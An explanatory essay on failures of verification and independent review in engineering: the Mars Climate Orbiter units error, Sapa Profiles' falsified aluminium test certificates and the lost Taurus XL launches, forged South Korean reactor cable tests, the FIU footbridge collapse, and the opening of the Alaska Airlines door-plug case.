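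The orbiter used spinning wheels to keep itself pointed the right way. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, and the wheels absorbed the resulting twist by spinning faster. Periodically, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to let the wheels slow down, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was going.

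The size of a push is its impulse, or force multiplied by time. The interface specification, the document that defined the file's contents, required newton-seconds. As NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) established, Lockheed Martin's software produced pound-force seconds instead. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so:

impulse in newton-seconds = 4.45 × impulse in pound-force seconds

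If a firing had an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 1. JPL's software read this as 1 newton-second and modelled only 22% of the real impulse.

Dividing the impulse by the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms gives a rough speed change of 7.1 millimetres per second for this firing, of which the navigators' model would include only 1.6. If uncorrected, the missing 5.5 millimetres per second would put the spacecraft about 14 kilometres from its predicted position after 30 days. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to even out the pressure of sunlight, but they later decided this was unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

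The growing error was hard to detect by tracking from Earth because navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which directly shows only movement towards or away from Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. It was also at right angles to the flight path, so it changed how closely the orbiter would pass Mars.

### From 226 kilometres to 57

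On 15 September 1999 the orbiter made its fourth course correction, which should have brought it to within 226 kilometres of the surface on its first pass. It needed to stay above about 80 kilometres to survive the atmosphere. As it approached Mars, the planet's gravity affected its motion more strongly, and the navigators' estimates improved.

| When the navigators made the estimate | Lowest altitude on the first pass |
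|---|---|
| Target of the correction on 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine fired on 23 September | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The true path was therefore 169 kilometres below the target, more than the safety margin of 146 kilometres. The orbiter fired its engine on time, passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and was not heard from again. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went into orbit around the Sun.

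The last estimate before the engine fired was 30 kilometres above the limit, which may have reassured staff. But the estimates had fallen by more than 100 kilometres in eight days, and nobody could explain why. The mission plan included an optional fifth correction that could have raised the path. Staff discussed it shortly before arrival but did not attempt it. They had not prepared the procedures or agreed on what would trigger it, and the commands for entering orbit took priority. A change could also have delayed the orbiter's move to its final orbit, where it had to relay signals for a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander.

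### The untested file and the informal warnings

Lockheed Martin's programmers had the right requirement in writing, but a later safety message, NASA (2009), reports that neither they nor the testers used the specification properly. An end-to-end test would have been the obvious safeguard. Engineers could have worked out the effect of a thruster firing by hand, run the same firing through Lockheed Martin's software and then JPL's, and compared the answers. The software's answer would have been too small by a factor of 4.45. The mishap board found no sign that anyone had done such a test, and it was unclear whether the ground software had been independently verified at all.

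For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the file because its format was wrong. They relied on e-mails from Lockheed Martin telling them when the thrusters fired, and estimated the effects themselves. They began using the file in April 1999, and within a week, five months before the orbiter reached Mars, it was apparent that the file understated the thrusters' pushes.

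The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the same pushes, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The NASA board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the mistake. The navigators also calculated the path in three ways, using two types of tracking data separately and together. The calculations from Doppler data alone kept putting the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did, and the navigators never found out why.

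JPL had a formal system for such problems, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, which would have tracked the discrepancy until somebody resolved it. The navigators used e-mail instead, and some members of the project did not know what the formal reports were for. No one was responsible for making sure that the right person read the e-mails and acted on them. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The wrong units were discovered two days later.

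The navigators were in a poor position to press the point. They had joined shortly before launch, had not attended the design reviews, and assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. Their team was running three missions at once, and only one navigator and the team's leader worked on this one. Many people also felt that getting into orbit around Mars was routine.

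### A faulty instrument and an unverified interface

Everyone at Perkin-Elmer who approved the mirror relied on the same faulty instrument. Repeating the tests with that instrument, however carefully, would have produced the same wrong result. Catching the error required a measurement by a different method, and Perkin-Elmer already had two such measurements.

On the Mars mission, Lockheed Martin's software wrote a file in pound-seconds, while JPL's navigators assumed newton-seconds, as the specification required. Each organisation's work could look consistent on its own, so the check had to compare what one produced with what the other expected. A correct specification was not enough, because the requirement had reached the contractor but no one had verified that the file met it. (A mistaken belief about internet access in AI tests, discussed in a later section, also arose between organisations.)

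The two groups also treated the contrary evidence differently. Perkin-Elmer's engineers attributed it to the other instruments being unreliable but did not test that explanation, which they could have started to do by checking their own figures for the instruments' accuracy. JPL's navigators carried on while they looked for an explanation. The navigators are easier to sympathise with, because their data were confusing and the effect was hard to see from Earth. But both groups kept relying on the figures in doubt, even though the disagreement showed that at least one set of figures had to be wrong.

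### Were the budget cuts to blame?

Some investigators of the Mars losses emphasized a lack of money. Mars Polar Lander failed in December 1999, less than three months after the orbiter, and NASA appointed a team to examine both. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) found that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. The orbiter and lander together cost about $190 million to build, while Mars Pathfinder, a successful low-cost lander, had cost about $200 million and carried about a third as much science. The launch date, rocket, scientific payload and budget were all fixed, so when money ran short the managers could only take more risk.

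A. Thomas Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive who presented the findings, cited inadequate analysis, tests, staffing and training, according to CBS News. Cowen, in *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs*, summed up the causes as too little money, inexperienced managers and insufficient testing. Edward Euler, who directed Lockheed Martin's Mars programme, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) of the lander, "We did this job with a hell of a lot less people." He said the company would have tested it more with more money and time.

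The contractor still bears some of the blame. The assessment team called the wrong units the direct cause of the orbiter's loss, and it named Lockheed Martin's aggressive proposal as one reason for the small budget. NASA's managers were also at fault. JPL believed that NASA headquarters would not allow any cost increase and did not press its concerns, and headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was workable.

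The cuts largely explain why so few people could have caught the mistake. The mishap board's second report, NASA (2000), found that JPL had barely overseen Lockheed Martin's work on the spacecraft's subsystems. To save money, the project had chosen not to involve JPL's technical divisions fully. At the time, NASA was moving from oversight of its contractors to insight, with far fewer people to monitor them. More money could also have paid for a second navigator, better training for Lockheed Martin's inexperienced programmers and a proper test of the software.

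But the board considered the cuts less important than the project's failure to follow a disciplined process, and the details mostly support that view. Writing a formal report instead of an e-mail would have cost almost nothing, and the spacecraft was already sending the correct figures to Earth. The engineers found the error within two days of the meeting in September, so they could probably have found it in April. It is harder to say whether an overworked team would have called a meeting then without more staff. The shortage of money made the error more likely to go uncorrected, but the loss was not inevitable.

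The argument is weaker for Hubble, which was not a low-budget project. Perkin-Elmer's contract had grown to several times its original cost by 1981 and 1982. But the project was under severe pressure because it was far behind schedule and threatened with cancellation. The NASA board thought this had probably distracted managers and discouraged them from considering independent tests. When the polishing ended, Perkin-Elmer abandoned the final review of the test data and reassigned the team to save money. That review might have caught the error if the reviewers had been willing to question the reflective corrector. But Perkin-Elmer had already paid for the tests that showed the fault, and NASA had already paid for Kodak's mirror.

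## Rocket fairings and nuclear cables: falsified test certificates

From about 1996 to September 2015, staff at Sapa Profiles, an aluminium supplier in Oregon, knowingly certified metal that had failed its tests. NASA blames Sapa's metal for the loss of two satellites. The engineers who worked on Hubble and Mars Climate Orbiter, by contrast, did not know that their figures were wrong.

Fraud needs different controls from honest error. Someone who has made a mistake will usually help find it once a colleague raises a doubt. At Sapa, the people who falsified results also ran the laboratory, decided what went on the certificates and knew when auditors were coming.

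Sapa's parent company admitted the facts of the fraud in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), which postponed the parent's prosecution for three years. Sapa itself agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud. The company still contests whether its metal caused the launch failures.

### What a tensile test measures

Sapa made extrusions, which are lengths of aluminium pushed through a shaped die. Their strength depends on how the factory heats and cools them, so it can vary from one lot to the next. To check a lot, a technician puts a small sample in a machine that slowly stretches it until it breaks and records the force. The test gives three results:

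- yield strength, the stress at which the sample becomes permanently deformed
- ultimate tensile strength, the greatest stress the sample can take before it breaks
- elongation, how much longer the sample becomes before it breaks

Industry specifications set requirements for each combination of alloy and treatment. If a sample failed, the rules that applied to Sapa required two passing retests; otherwise, the metal had to be scrapped. A buyer cannot tell by looking at the metal whether it meets the requirements, so the buyer has to trust the certificate or cut and test another sample.

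### How Sapa's staff changed the results

At first, Sapa employees falsified the test results by hand. The laboratory at the company's main plant wrote its results on a form and faxed it to a smaller plant nearby, where the manager reviewed it. He and others there changed failing numbers into passing ones, for example by turning a 1 into a 7, or covered them with correction fluid and wrote in new ones. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes used ink of a different colour from the original. Someone then wrote "OK" beside the result, and an administrative assistant typed the false figure onto the certificate.

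An order from spring 2002 shows how a supplier can slip from honest reporting into fraud. Two contractors had ordered about 45 extrusions for US government missiles. The first two batches failed, and Sapa told one of the contractors about the second failure. It then sent four samples from a third batch to an outside laboratory, and all four failed. This time the plant's staff changed an elongation result from 5 to 8, whited out another failing result on the same form and sent certificates to both contractors. Metal from this batch reached the Defense Department's Missile Defense Agency.

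The second scheme used Sapa's computers. Dennis Balius, who supervised the testing laboratory, told technicians to "bump" failing results up to passing ones. His written instructions for doing so had begun as a guide to correcting typing errors. He also had technicians break the testing rules by cutting samples incorrectly, doing one retest instead of two, and running the machine too fast to get through more tests. They slowed it to the proper speed before customers or auditors visited.

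| | Changes by hand | Changes by computer |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | A plant manager | Dennis Balius, laboratory supervisor |
| Period | About 1996 to 2006 | About 2002 to September 2015 |
| Altered results identified | About 2,019 | At least 4,126 |
| Customers affected | More than 200 | About 251 |
| Sapa's profit on the orders | About $420,000 | About $1.42 million |
| Bonuses paid to the leader | About $170,000 | About $51,000 |

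The count for the computer scheme is too low, partly because some data no longer exist. The bonuses depended partly on production, so scrapping metal could reduce them, but the figures cover each man's whole bonus, not just what he gained by fraud. Sapa's own profit on the orders averaged less than $100,000 a year over 19 years, very little for a firm of about 650 people. Avoiding delays and scrap was probably a large part of the motive.

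### From the extrusions to the fairing

The Taurus XL was a small rocket that Orbital Sciences built and NASA hired to launch satellites. A two-part shell called a fairing protected the satellite on the way up. The rocket had to drop the fairing about three minutes after lift-off because it could not reach orbit with the extra weight.

Frangible joints, which are made to break on command, held the fairing together. Two, called the side rails, ran lengthwise between the halves, and a third went around the base. Inside each joint was a steel tube containing an explosive cord in a rubber holder. When the cord went off, the tube expanded and was supposed to crack the aluminium around it. Diegelman, Hinkel and colleagues, NASA engineers who worked on a later joint of this kind, write that such joints release no debris, cause less shock than a cutting charge and weigh less than a set of explosive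 bolts.

Sapa supplied aluminium for these joints, Ensign-Bickford made the joint assembly, and Orbital built the rocket. According to NASA, Sapa gave Orbital false certificates for the extrusions in the fairing rails. NASA was therefore relying on test results from a firm it had no contract with.

In 2009 a Taurus XL carrying the Orbiting Carbon Observatory failed to shed its fairing and fell into the Pacific near Antarctica. Investigators could not find the root cause but listed four possibilities, including a base joint that had not broken completely and a fault in the gas system that pushed the fairing halves apart. Before the next flight, engineers replaced the gas system and added a sensor to it. In March 2011 the next Taurus XL, carrying the climate satellite Glory, failed in the same way.

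This time the sensor showed that the gas system had worked and the base joint had separated. NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release* reports that one of the side rails had not fully broken near the nose, but again the board could not say why.

NASA put the cost of the carbon observatory mission at $209 million and that of Glory at about $388 million, a total of about $597 million. It later said the two failures cost more than $700 million, but did not give a breakdown. NASA launched a replacement for the carbon observatory in 2014 but did not replace Glory, according to Gizmodo's *NASA Says Fraudulent Supplier Caused It to Lose Two Climate Satellites*.

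### The dispute over the cause

In 2019, after years of further investigation, NASA named Sapa's metal the technical root cause of both failures. Sapa disputes this. The Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* notes that the civil settlement included no finding of liability and that NASA's claims about the launches remain allegations.

NASA tested extrusions connected with a March 2007 order that Sapa had certified as passing, and they failed. But nobody could recover the original test data, so it is unclear whether Balius's laboratory had altered the results, and the agreed statement of facts does not connect this order to either lost rocket. The joints that flew cannot be tested, because they burned up on the way down or are at the bottom of the ocean.

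The failure had other possible causes. Before the fraud came to light, the Glory board thought the rubber charge holder might have slumped under the acceleration and vibration of launch, leaving part of the rail unbroken. The board found no evidence that anyone had analysed in detail how this joint could fail. Most of the qualification tests had used small-scale pieces, and they did not always include full flight conditions.

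It is also not obvious how the metal would have stopped the joint from breaking. The altered results were for metal that had fallen below a minimum, and one might expect weak metal to break more easily. Part of the answer may be that softer metal can stretch instead of cracking, but NASA's press statement gives no mechanism. Quartz's *Metal fraud cost NASA two satellites worth $700 million* reports that NASA thought the parts were probably too thick for the charge to break. If so, a tensile test alone might not have revealed the problem, because it measures the material's strength, not the part's thickness.

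NASA is not a neutral judge, since it chose the rocket and approved the flights. Still, Sapa's metal seems fairly likely to have contributed. Orbital and NASA probably share some responsibility, because they flew a joint without establishing how much variation in the metal it could tolerate. The Glory board recommended that Orbital control its manufacturing tightly enough that such variation would not stop the joint from working.

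### How the fraud came to light

Sapa's staff noticed both schemes years before any customer did. Towards the end of the handwritten scheme, the plant manager told an employee not to let Balius, who was auditing the plant, look in a certain filing cabinet. The employee looked inside and found years of altered forms. The employee first told Balius, who was by then altering results himself, and a few months later the quality manager at the main plant. The quality manager replied that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. It did, but Balius's laboratory was able to go on altering results electronically.

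In July 2014 a laboratory technician wrote in an e-mail to the main plant's manager, "I have received instruction from quality management to fake tests," and added that the e-mail would probably get the technician fired if quality management saw it. The plant manager passed the matter to the same quality manager who had heard the earlier complaint and told him to speak to the technician, and the falsification continued.

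NASA's inquiry into the launches exposed the falsification. In April 2013 the agency's inspector general, who investigates fraud, subpoenaed documents from Sapa. Sapa first supplied black-and-white scans, which hid the different inks. When the investigators asked for the originals in 2014, Sapa's lawyers saw the changes while collecting the documents. The lawyers then interviewed Balius and the main plant's manager, but neither mentioned the computer scheme. The scheme continued during the investigation until Sapa's lawyers and quality staff discovered it in the summer of 2015.

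The settlement of about $46 million consisted of $34.1 million in restitution to NASA, the Missile Defense Agency and commercial customers, $1.8 million in forfeited profits, and another $11 million for the two agencies. Balius had pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a three-year prison sentence. The US government has excluded Sapa from its contracts since September 2015.

A better complaints procedure at Sapa might have ended the fraud earlier, but only if complaints went to someone outside the plant's management and quality department. A buyer could also have let its suppliers' staff report problems to it directly. Sapa later automated its tensile testing, which makes it harder to alter a number between the machine and the certificate. But Balius's scheme shows that software does not help if the supervisor can edit the records.

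### When the outside tester takes part

In the 2002 order, the outside laboratory reported four failures to Sapa, which altered the figures and produced its own certificate. If the laboratory had also sent its report directly to the customers, they would have known that the metal had failed. An honest outside tester can therefore be an effective control when a supplier falsifies its own results, provided the tester's results do not reach the buyer through the supplier.

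In South Korea, the outside tester took part in the fraud. In May 2013 the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, announced that the test reports on control cables for four reactors were forged. These cables carry signals to safety equipment and must keep working in the heat and steam of an accident.

- JS Cable made the cables.
- Saehan TEP, a private testing firm, was supposed to show that they would survive an accident. It sent samples to a laboratory in Canada and altered the results when some of them failed.
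- KEPCO Engineering & Construction, which designs the country's reactors, checked and approved the test reports.
- Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run utility, bought the cables and operated the reactors.

An anonymous tip led the regulator to the forgery, and the regulator ordered two operating reactors, Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1, to shut down. Shin Kori 1 was already closed for maintenance and had to stay closed, and Shin Wolsong 2 had not yet started operating. By October 2013, prosecutors had indicted 100 people in a wider scandal over reactor parts, including a former head of the utility, who was charged with bribery.

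This arrangement looked stronger than Sapa's because a separate firm did the testing and a third reviewed it. But getting the report directly from Saehan would not have helped the utility, because the report itself was false. The utility needed the Canadian laboratory's original results, or a test by a laboratory it had chosen itself. Paying the tester directly may also help (a later section describes a randomised trial of inspectors' pay). These measures would still not be enough if the buyer's own staff were corrupt.

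### What a retest would have caught

Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, said after the Sapa settlement that the agency runs some of its own tests but cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. That is reasonable, but a buyer can learn a lot about a supplier by retesting a sample of its parts.

Suppose a supplier falsifies the results for 5% of its lots. The buyer picks 20 lots at random, cuts its own samples and tests them in its own laboratory. Assume that a falsified lot always fails the retest, that the supplier makes many more than 20 lots, and that it cannot tell which ones the buyer will choose. Each lot has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%:

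chance of catching the supplier = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Share of lots falsified | Chance that a falsified lot fails the retest | Lots retested | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 20 | 64% |
| 5% | 80% | 20 | 56% |
| 1% | 100% | 20 | 18% |
| 5% | 100% | 59 | 95% |

Sapa's case is probably closer to the second row than the first. The company's metal was inconsistent, so a second sample from a bad lot might have passed.

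Honest lots can also fail a retest for the same reason. If 2% of them do, a buyer who retests 20 lots from an honest supplier has a 33% chance of at least one failure. A single failed retest does not prove fraud, but it gives the buyer a good reason to ask for the original laboratory record and compare it with the certificate. At Sapa's smaller plant, the buyer would have found correction fluid on the form. For the 2007 order, no record was left to compare, which suggests that contracts should require suppliers to keep the original data for as long as the parts are in use.

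Customers could detect false results much more reliably by sharing what their retests find. The computer scheme produced about 16 known false results per customer over about 12 years, so a single customer might have retested for years without finding one. Under the same assumptions as before, if ten customers had each retested 20 lots from a supplier that falsified 5% of them, at least one customer would almost certainly have found a false result, but the others would have benefited only if it told them.

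Suppliers also can't prepare for a retest as easily as for an audit. Sapa's technicians could slow their machine before a visit, but they could not influence a test on a sample that a customer had cut from delivered metal. In South Korea, JS Cable's products for two more reactors, Shin Kori 3 and 4, also failed new tests in autumn 2013, and the utility had to replace them. Testing a cable under accident conditions is much harder than pulling a strip of aluminium apart, so most buyers would have to hire a second laboratory to do it.

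A 64% chance of exposing a dishonest supplier is useful to a buyer that will place many more orders, but it does not make any particular rocket safe. For parts whose failure could end a mission, the buyer should test every lot. Testing every lot of the metal in these joints would often have been affordable. In 2000, for example, one contractor ordered just five extrusions for joints on government rockets or missiles, and Sapa filled the order with falsely certified metal.

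## The Florida International University bridge: an independent review that missed the error

An outside engineering firm certified the design of a footbridge in Miami without checking the joint that later broke. Florida International University (FIU) was building the bridge over SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road beside its campus. On 15 March 2018, five days after a crew set the 174-foot main span on its piers, the span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. The collapse killed one worker and five people in the cars and injured ten others.

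The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB traced the collapse to the designer's calculation errors and named the inadequate outside review as a contributing cause. In *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, a report for the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), Ayub (2019) also found the design deficient and criticised the contractor and the inspector for deferring to the designer while the bridge cracked.

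### The firms

- FIU was the customer and paid for the bridge with federal grants.
- The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) supervised FIU's use of the money and had authority over the road.
- MCM was the prime contractor, under a "design-build" contract that made it responsible for both the design and the construction.
- FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge as MCM's subcontractor and supplied the engineer of record, who had the same kind of duty as Gillum at the Hyatt.
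- Louis Berger reviewed FIGG's design under a contract with FIGG.
- Bolton, Perez and Associates inspected the construction for FIU.

The inspector therefore worked for the customer, but the reviewer worked for the firm whose design it was reviewing.

### How the joint carried the load

A truss is a frame of straight members that meet at joints called nodes. Most truss bridges are steel and have two trusses side by side. The FIU bridge had a single row of concrete members down the middle, connecting the deck to a canopy above it. The NTSB found no other bridge like it. With only one truss, the failure of one critical node could bring down the whole span.

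The node that failed was at the north end, where a sloping member (number 11) and an upright one (number 12) met the deck. Member 11 came down at about 32 degrees, so it pushed outwards, towards the end of the bridge, about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed down on the deck.

MCM had cast the deck first and the members later, so fresh concrete met hardened concrete at the node. The outward push tended to slide the members along this surface and off the end of the deck, an effect that engineers call interface shear. Under the national bridge code, the joint's resistance is:

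resistance = cohesion + friction factor × (strength of the steel bars crossing the joint + clamping force)

The clamping force is the downward force that presses the two surfaces together. FIGG set cohesion, the bond between the two layers of concrete, to zero and used a friction factor of 1. Under those assumptions, friction from member 11's downward force could resist only about 60% of the member's outward push, so the steel bars had to resist the rest.

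FIGG made mistakes on both sides of the comparison. It designed the node for an outward push of just under 1 million pounds. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge with different software, and all four got about 1.8 million pounds. These figures include the safety margins that the code requires. One of FIGG's models, of the finished bridge, had produced about 2 million pounds at this node, but FIGG used two other models for the design, and the NTSB could not determine why.

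FIGG also overestimated the joint's resistance by about 20%. To be safe, a designer assumes that the bridge is heavier than it is when its weight is a load, and lighter when its weight helps to hold something in place. FIGG multiplied the weight by 1.25 in both cases, although the highway agency strongly recommends 0.9 when the weight helps. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians towards the clamping force, although the bridge would often be empty.

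Because of these errors, FIGG's design had far too little steel across the joint. The bars it relied on under member 11 had a total cross-section of 4.8 square inches. The highway agency calculated that the joint needed about 13 square inches more, or nearly four times as much steel in all. Two of the eight bars also added no resistance at the first crack, which passed above them. Tests found no fault with the concrete or steel.

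### A review that the designer bought

FDOT required an independent review for bridges of this class. Its manual called for the reviewer to verify the design with different programs and methods, not just check the designer's arithmetic. Under FIU's request for proposals, the design-build firm had to pay for the review.

MCM and FIGG at first proposed having another FIGG office do the independent review. In June 2016 FDOT told FIGG that the reviewer had to be a separate firm. FIGG had not budgeted for one, so it asked for bids and received three, for $110,000, $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger submitted the highest, described its scope as very thorough, and warned that "a lesser fee may be associated with less effort/value."

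The next day, 11 August, FIGG e-mailed Louis Berger that the scope was unchanged but the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger agreed the same day. It had cut its price by 45%, to just below the lowest rival bid, and its time from ten weeks to seven. MCM later agreed to cover the fee.

Louis Berger did build its own model in different software, as the manual required. But it modelled only the finished bridge and calculated only the forces within the members. It left out two things:

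- the stages of construction, including the one in which the main span stood alone on its piers, as it did when it fell
- the nodes, where the members joined the deck and the canopy

The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the nodes, but the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer." He said the construction stages were never in his scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the scope in the contract, and the design rules it incorporated called for checking the construction stages. FDOT's manual was less clear about the nodes, because it did not specifically require the reviewer to check all of them.

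Leaving out the nodes was probably the more serious of the two omissions. FIGG's model of the finished bridge had already shown the larger load at the node that failed, so Louis Berger could have found the weakness without modelling the construction stages if it had checked the nodes as well as the forces in the members.

Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans had passed an independent review and met state and federal requirements. Anyone who relied on these letters would have assumed somebody had checked the nodes. A reviewer can reasonably do less work for less money, but it has to state what it left out.

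Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. FDOT required a firm reviewing complex concrete bridges to have at least three engineers with five years' experience designing them. It had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013 for lack of this experience, but a processing error put the firm on the list of qualified firms on FDOT's website. Louis Berger cited the website when it told FIGG that it was qualified. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and FDOT did not check its records when the certificates arrived.

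FDOT's engineers had seen the danger in general terms, and in June 2016 they told FIGG that the design needed to pay particular attention to interface shear in every phase of stressing. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. But FDOT had marked its written comments as for information only, and it did only a "high-level" review, without checking FIGG's calculations. FDOT said the independent review was meant to do that. In all, 37 people from FDOT and other bodies reviewed plans for the bridge.

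There is no evidence that FIGG wanted a weak review. It presumably wanted a cheap and quick one, and it was negotiating with a firm that wanted the work. If FIU or FDOT had hired the reviewer, it might have chosen the lowest bid too. But the reviewer would then have discussed leaving out the nodes with a customer that had good reason to want them checked. (AI developers also pay for some of their own outside evaluations, which a later section examines.)

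### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers in the casting yard beside the road removed the temporary supports from under the span, and it carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found a break in the concrete at the node. Bolton, Perez reported the break four days later but mislabelled its location.

Workers moved the span onto its piers on 10 March. During the move, steel rods inside member 11 squeezed the concrete to stop it pulling apart. Once the span was in place, a crew loosened the rods, as the plans required, and the cracks grew much worse. Two days later MCM sent FIGG photographs and described some of the cracks as rather large and of concern.

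Engineers generally accept cracks up to about 0.016 inches wide in reinforced concrete. The widest cracks in the bridge were more than 40 times that width, and some cracks were three to four inches deep. FDOT's specifications generally treated cracks deeper than half an inch as structural and required the engineer of record to provide a signed and sealed evaluation. Ayub faulted Bolton, Perez for never classifying the cracks, which would have triggered that requirement.

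FIGG opened MCM's e-mail on the morning of 13 March and replied two hours later, "We do not see this as a safety issue." That evening it recommended tightening the rods in member 11 again. It reasoned that the cracks had grown when the crew loosened the rods, so the bridge should go "one step backwards." FIGG also believed the cracks had stopped growing since the move. MCM's staff had noted that the cracks were getting larger, but MCM did not correct FIGG.

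The post-tensioning firm, Structural Technologies, wrote to MCM on 14 March that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge before anyone did more work on it. MCM replied that FIGG had evaluated the cracks and found no safety concern, and asked for a crew as soon as possible.

At about eight the next morning, FIGG's engineer of record went up to inspect the cracks. An hour later he presented his findings to FDOT, FIU, MCM and Bolton, Perez. According to Ayub, he acknowledged that his calculations could not reproduce the cracks and that he did not know their cause. Bolton, Perez told him that the cracks were lengthening daily, but he still said they were not a safety concern.

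Two firms took minutes of the meeting. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, the engineer said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs, and FIGG assured attendees that the span was safe. FIGG's minutes leave out the remark about the photographs and state that "no one expressed concern with safety of the span suspended over the road."

Bolton, Perez learned at this meeting that the rods were to be tightened that day. It asked for a written plan and a review of the repair before the work began, but got only a verbal description. The crew was already setting up. The specialist who inspected such work for Bolton, Perez was not on site, so the firm sent two of its own employees to watch. The span fell at 1:46 p.m., just after the crew finished tightening the rods.

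### Who could have closed the road

About 60,000 vehicles a day used this part of SW 8th Street. Several parties at the meeting could have stopped the work or the traffic.

| Party | Power | What it did on 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| FDOT | Full authority to close state roads and bridges | Attended the meeting and left the road open |
| FIU | Could suspend MCM's work | Attended the meeting and let the work go ahead |
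| FIGG | Its engineer of record could direct a closure to protect the public | Said there was no safety concern |
| MCM | Had charge of the site and standing permission to close two lanes | Kept two lanes closed and had the rods tightened |
| Bolton, Perez | Could suspend work together with FDOT and FIU | Asked for a plan and a review, then watched |

The NTSB found that the parties did not discuss closing the road, taking workers off the bridge or propping it up. They relied on FIGG, the firm whose design was in question.

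Builders can normally defer to the engineer of record about whether a structure is strong enough. But MCM and Bolton, Perez did not need to know why the bridge was cracking to see that the cracking was getting worse and that FIGG could not explain it. Ayub called MCM's deference unreasonable largely for this reason. MCM and FIGG also had recent experience of closing the road, having arranged a full closure for the bridge's move five days earlier. FDOT gave investigators the example of another Florida bridge, where the engineer of record and the inspector had abandoned a repair in 2015 after the concrete began to break away.

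Bolton, Perez came closest to stopping the work when it requested a review. But the contract did not make that review a hold point, so the tightening could go ahead while the inspector waited for an answer.

### FIGG's defence

FIGG called OSHA's findings "factually inaccurate", according to ENR's *OSHA Investigation Slams FIGG for FIU Bridge Collapse*. It also defended the decision to tighten the rods. The engineer of record told the NTSB that tightening them returned the span to its "pre-existing condition" in the casting yard, and that it therefore was not a design change and did not need independent review.

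The NTSB disagreed. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown much larger, and the top of the node had already shifted north. Tightening the rods could not reverse that damage. The rods ran along the sloping member, so each extra pound of clamping force added about 1.6 pounds of outward push. The NTSB concluded that the repair changed the design and needed both an independent review and an engineer's seal. Ayub also thought it needed a review.

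FIGG, the designer, has a somewhat better argument about the surface of the joint. FIGG assumed in its calculations that workers would roughen the hardened concrete to a depth of a quarter of an inch before casting the members on top, but they did not do so at this node. FIGG's drawings specified roughening at some other joints but not at this one. However, FDOT's standard specifications required contractors to roughen hardened concrete in any case, so MCM seems to bear some responsibility for the smooth joint.

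The NTSB answered that even a roughened joint would have been too weak for the load and that the bridge "could have failed" anyway. It did not say the bridge would have failed that day, but a joint with about a quarter of the steel it needed was unsafe no matter how well MCM had prepared the surface.

### Florida's new rules

In July 2019 Florida amended its law on transport projects. FDOT must now review the design plans for any project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it, to see whether they meet its standards. This might not have prevented the FIU bridge collapse, because FDOT had reviewed that bridge's plans too, and the amendment does not mention checking the designer's calculations.

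When the NTSB adopted its report that October, FDOT was also considering new text for its manual on locally run projects. The draft would require that any question about closing a road to protect the public go to FDOT immediately, and that a qualified structural engineer consistently inspect any cracks.

The NTSB recommended two changes to FDOT's rules on independent review. The reviewer of a complex bridge would have to check the design calculations for the forces at every node, and produce FDOT's letter of qualification before certifying the plans. The first change would probably have exposed FIGG's error, and the second would have ruled out Louis Berger. But the designer would still choose and pay the reviewer, so it could hire the cheapest qualified firm and negotiate the price down.

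## Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems: repair work without a record or an inspection

In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened a panel on an aircraft and closed it again without the four bolts that should have held it in place. No inspector checked the panel, because nobody had recorded that it had been opened. On 5 January 2024 the panel came off in flight, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon.

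The airplane, a Boeing 737-9 with 177 people on board, was climbing through 14,830 feet. The loss of the panel left a hole beside row 26, and headrests and a tray table were lost from the nearest seats. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed about 14 minutes later. The airplane had been in service for eight weeks. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs its time in the factory from production records, messages, photographs and interviews.

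### How the plug stayed in place

The 737-9 has an opening on each side, behind the wing, for an extra emergency exit. If an airline's seating plan does not require the exit, Boeing fills the opening with a plug, a panel that is lighter than a door and measures about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. The plug has an ordinary window, and from inside the cabin it looks like the rest of the wall.

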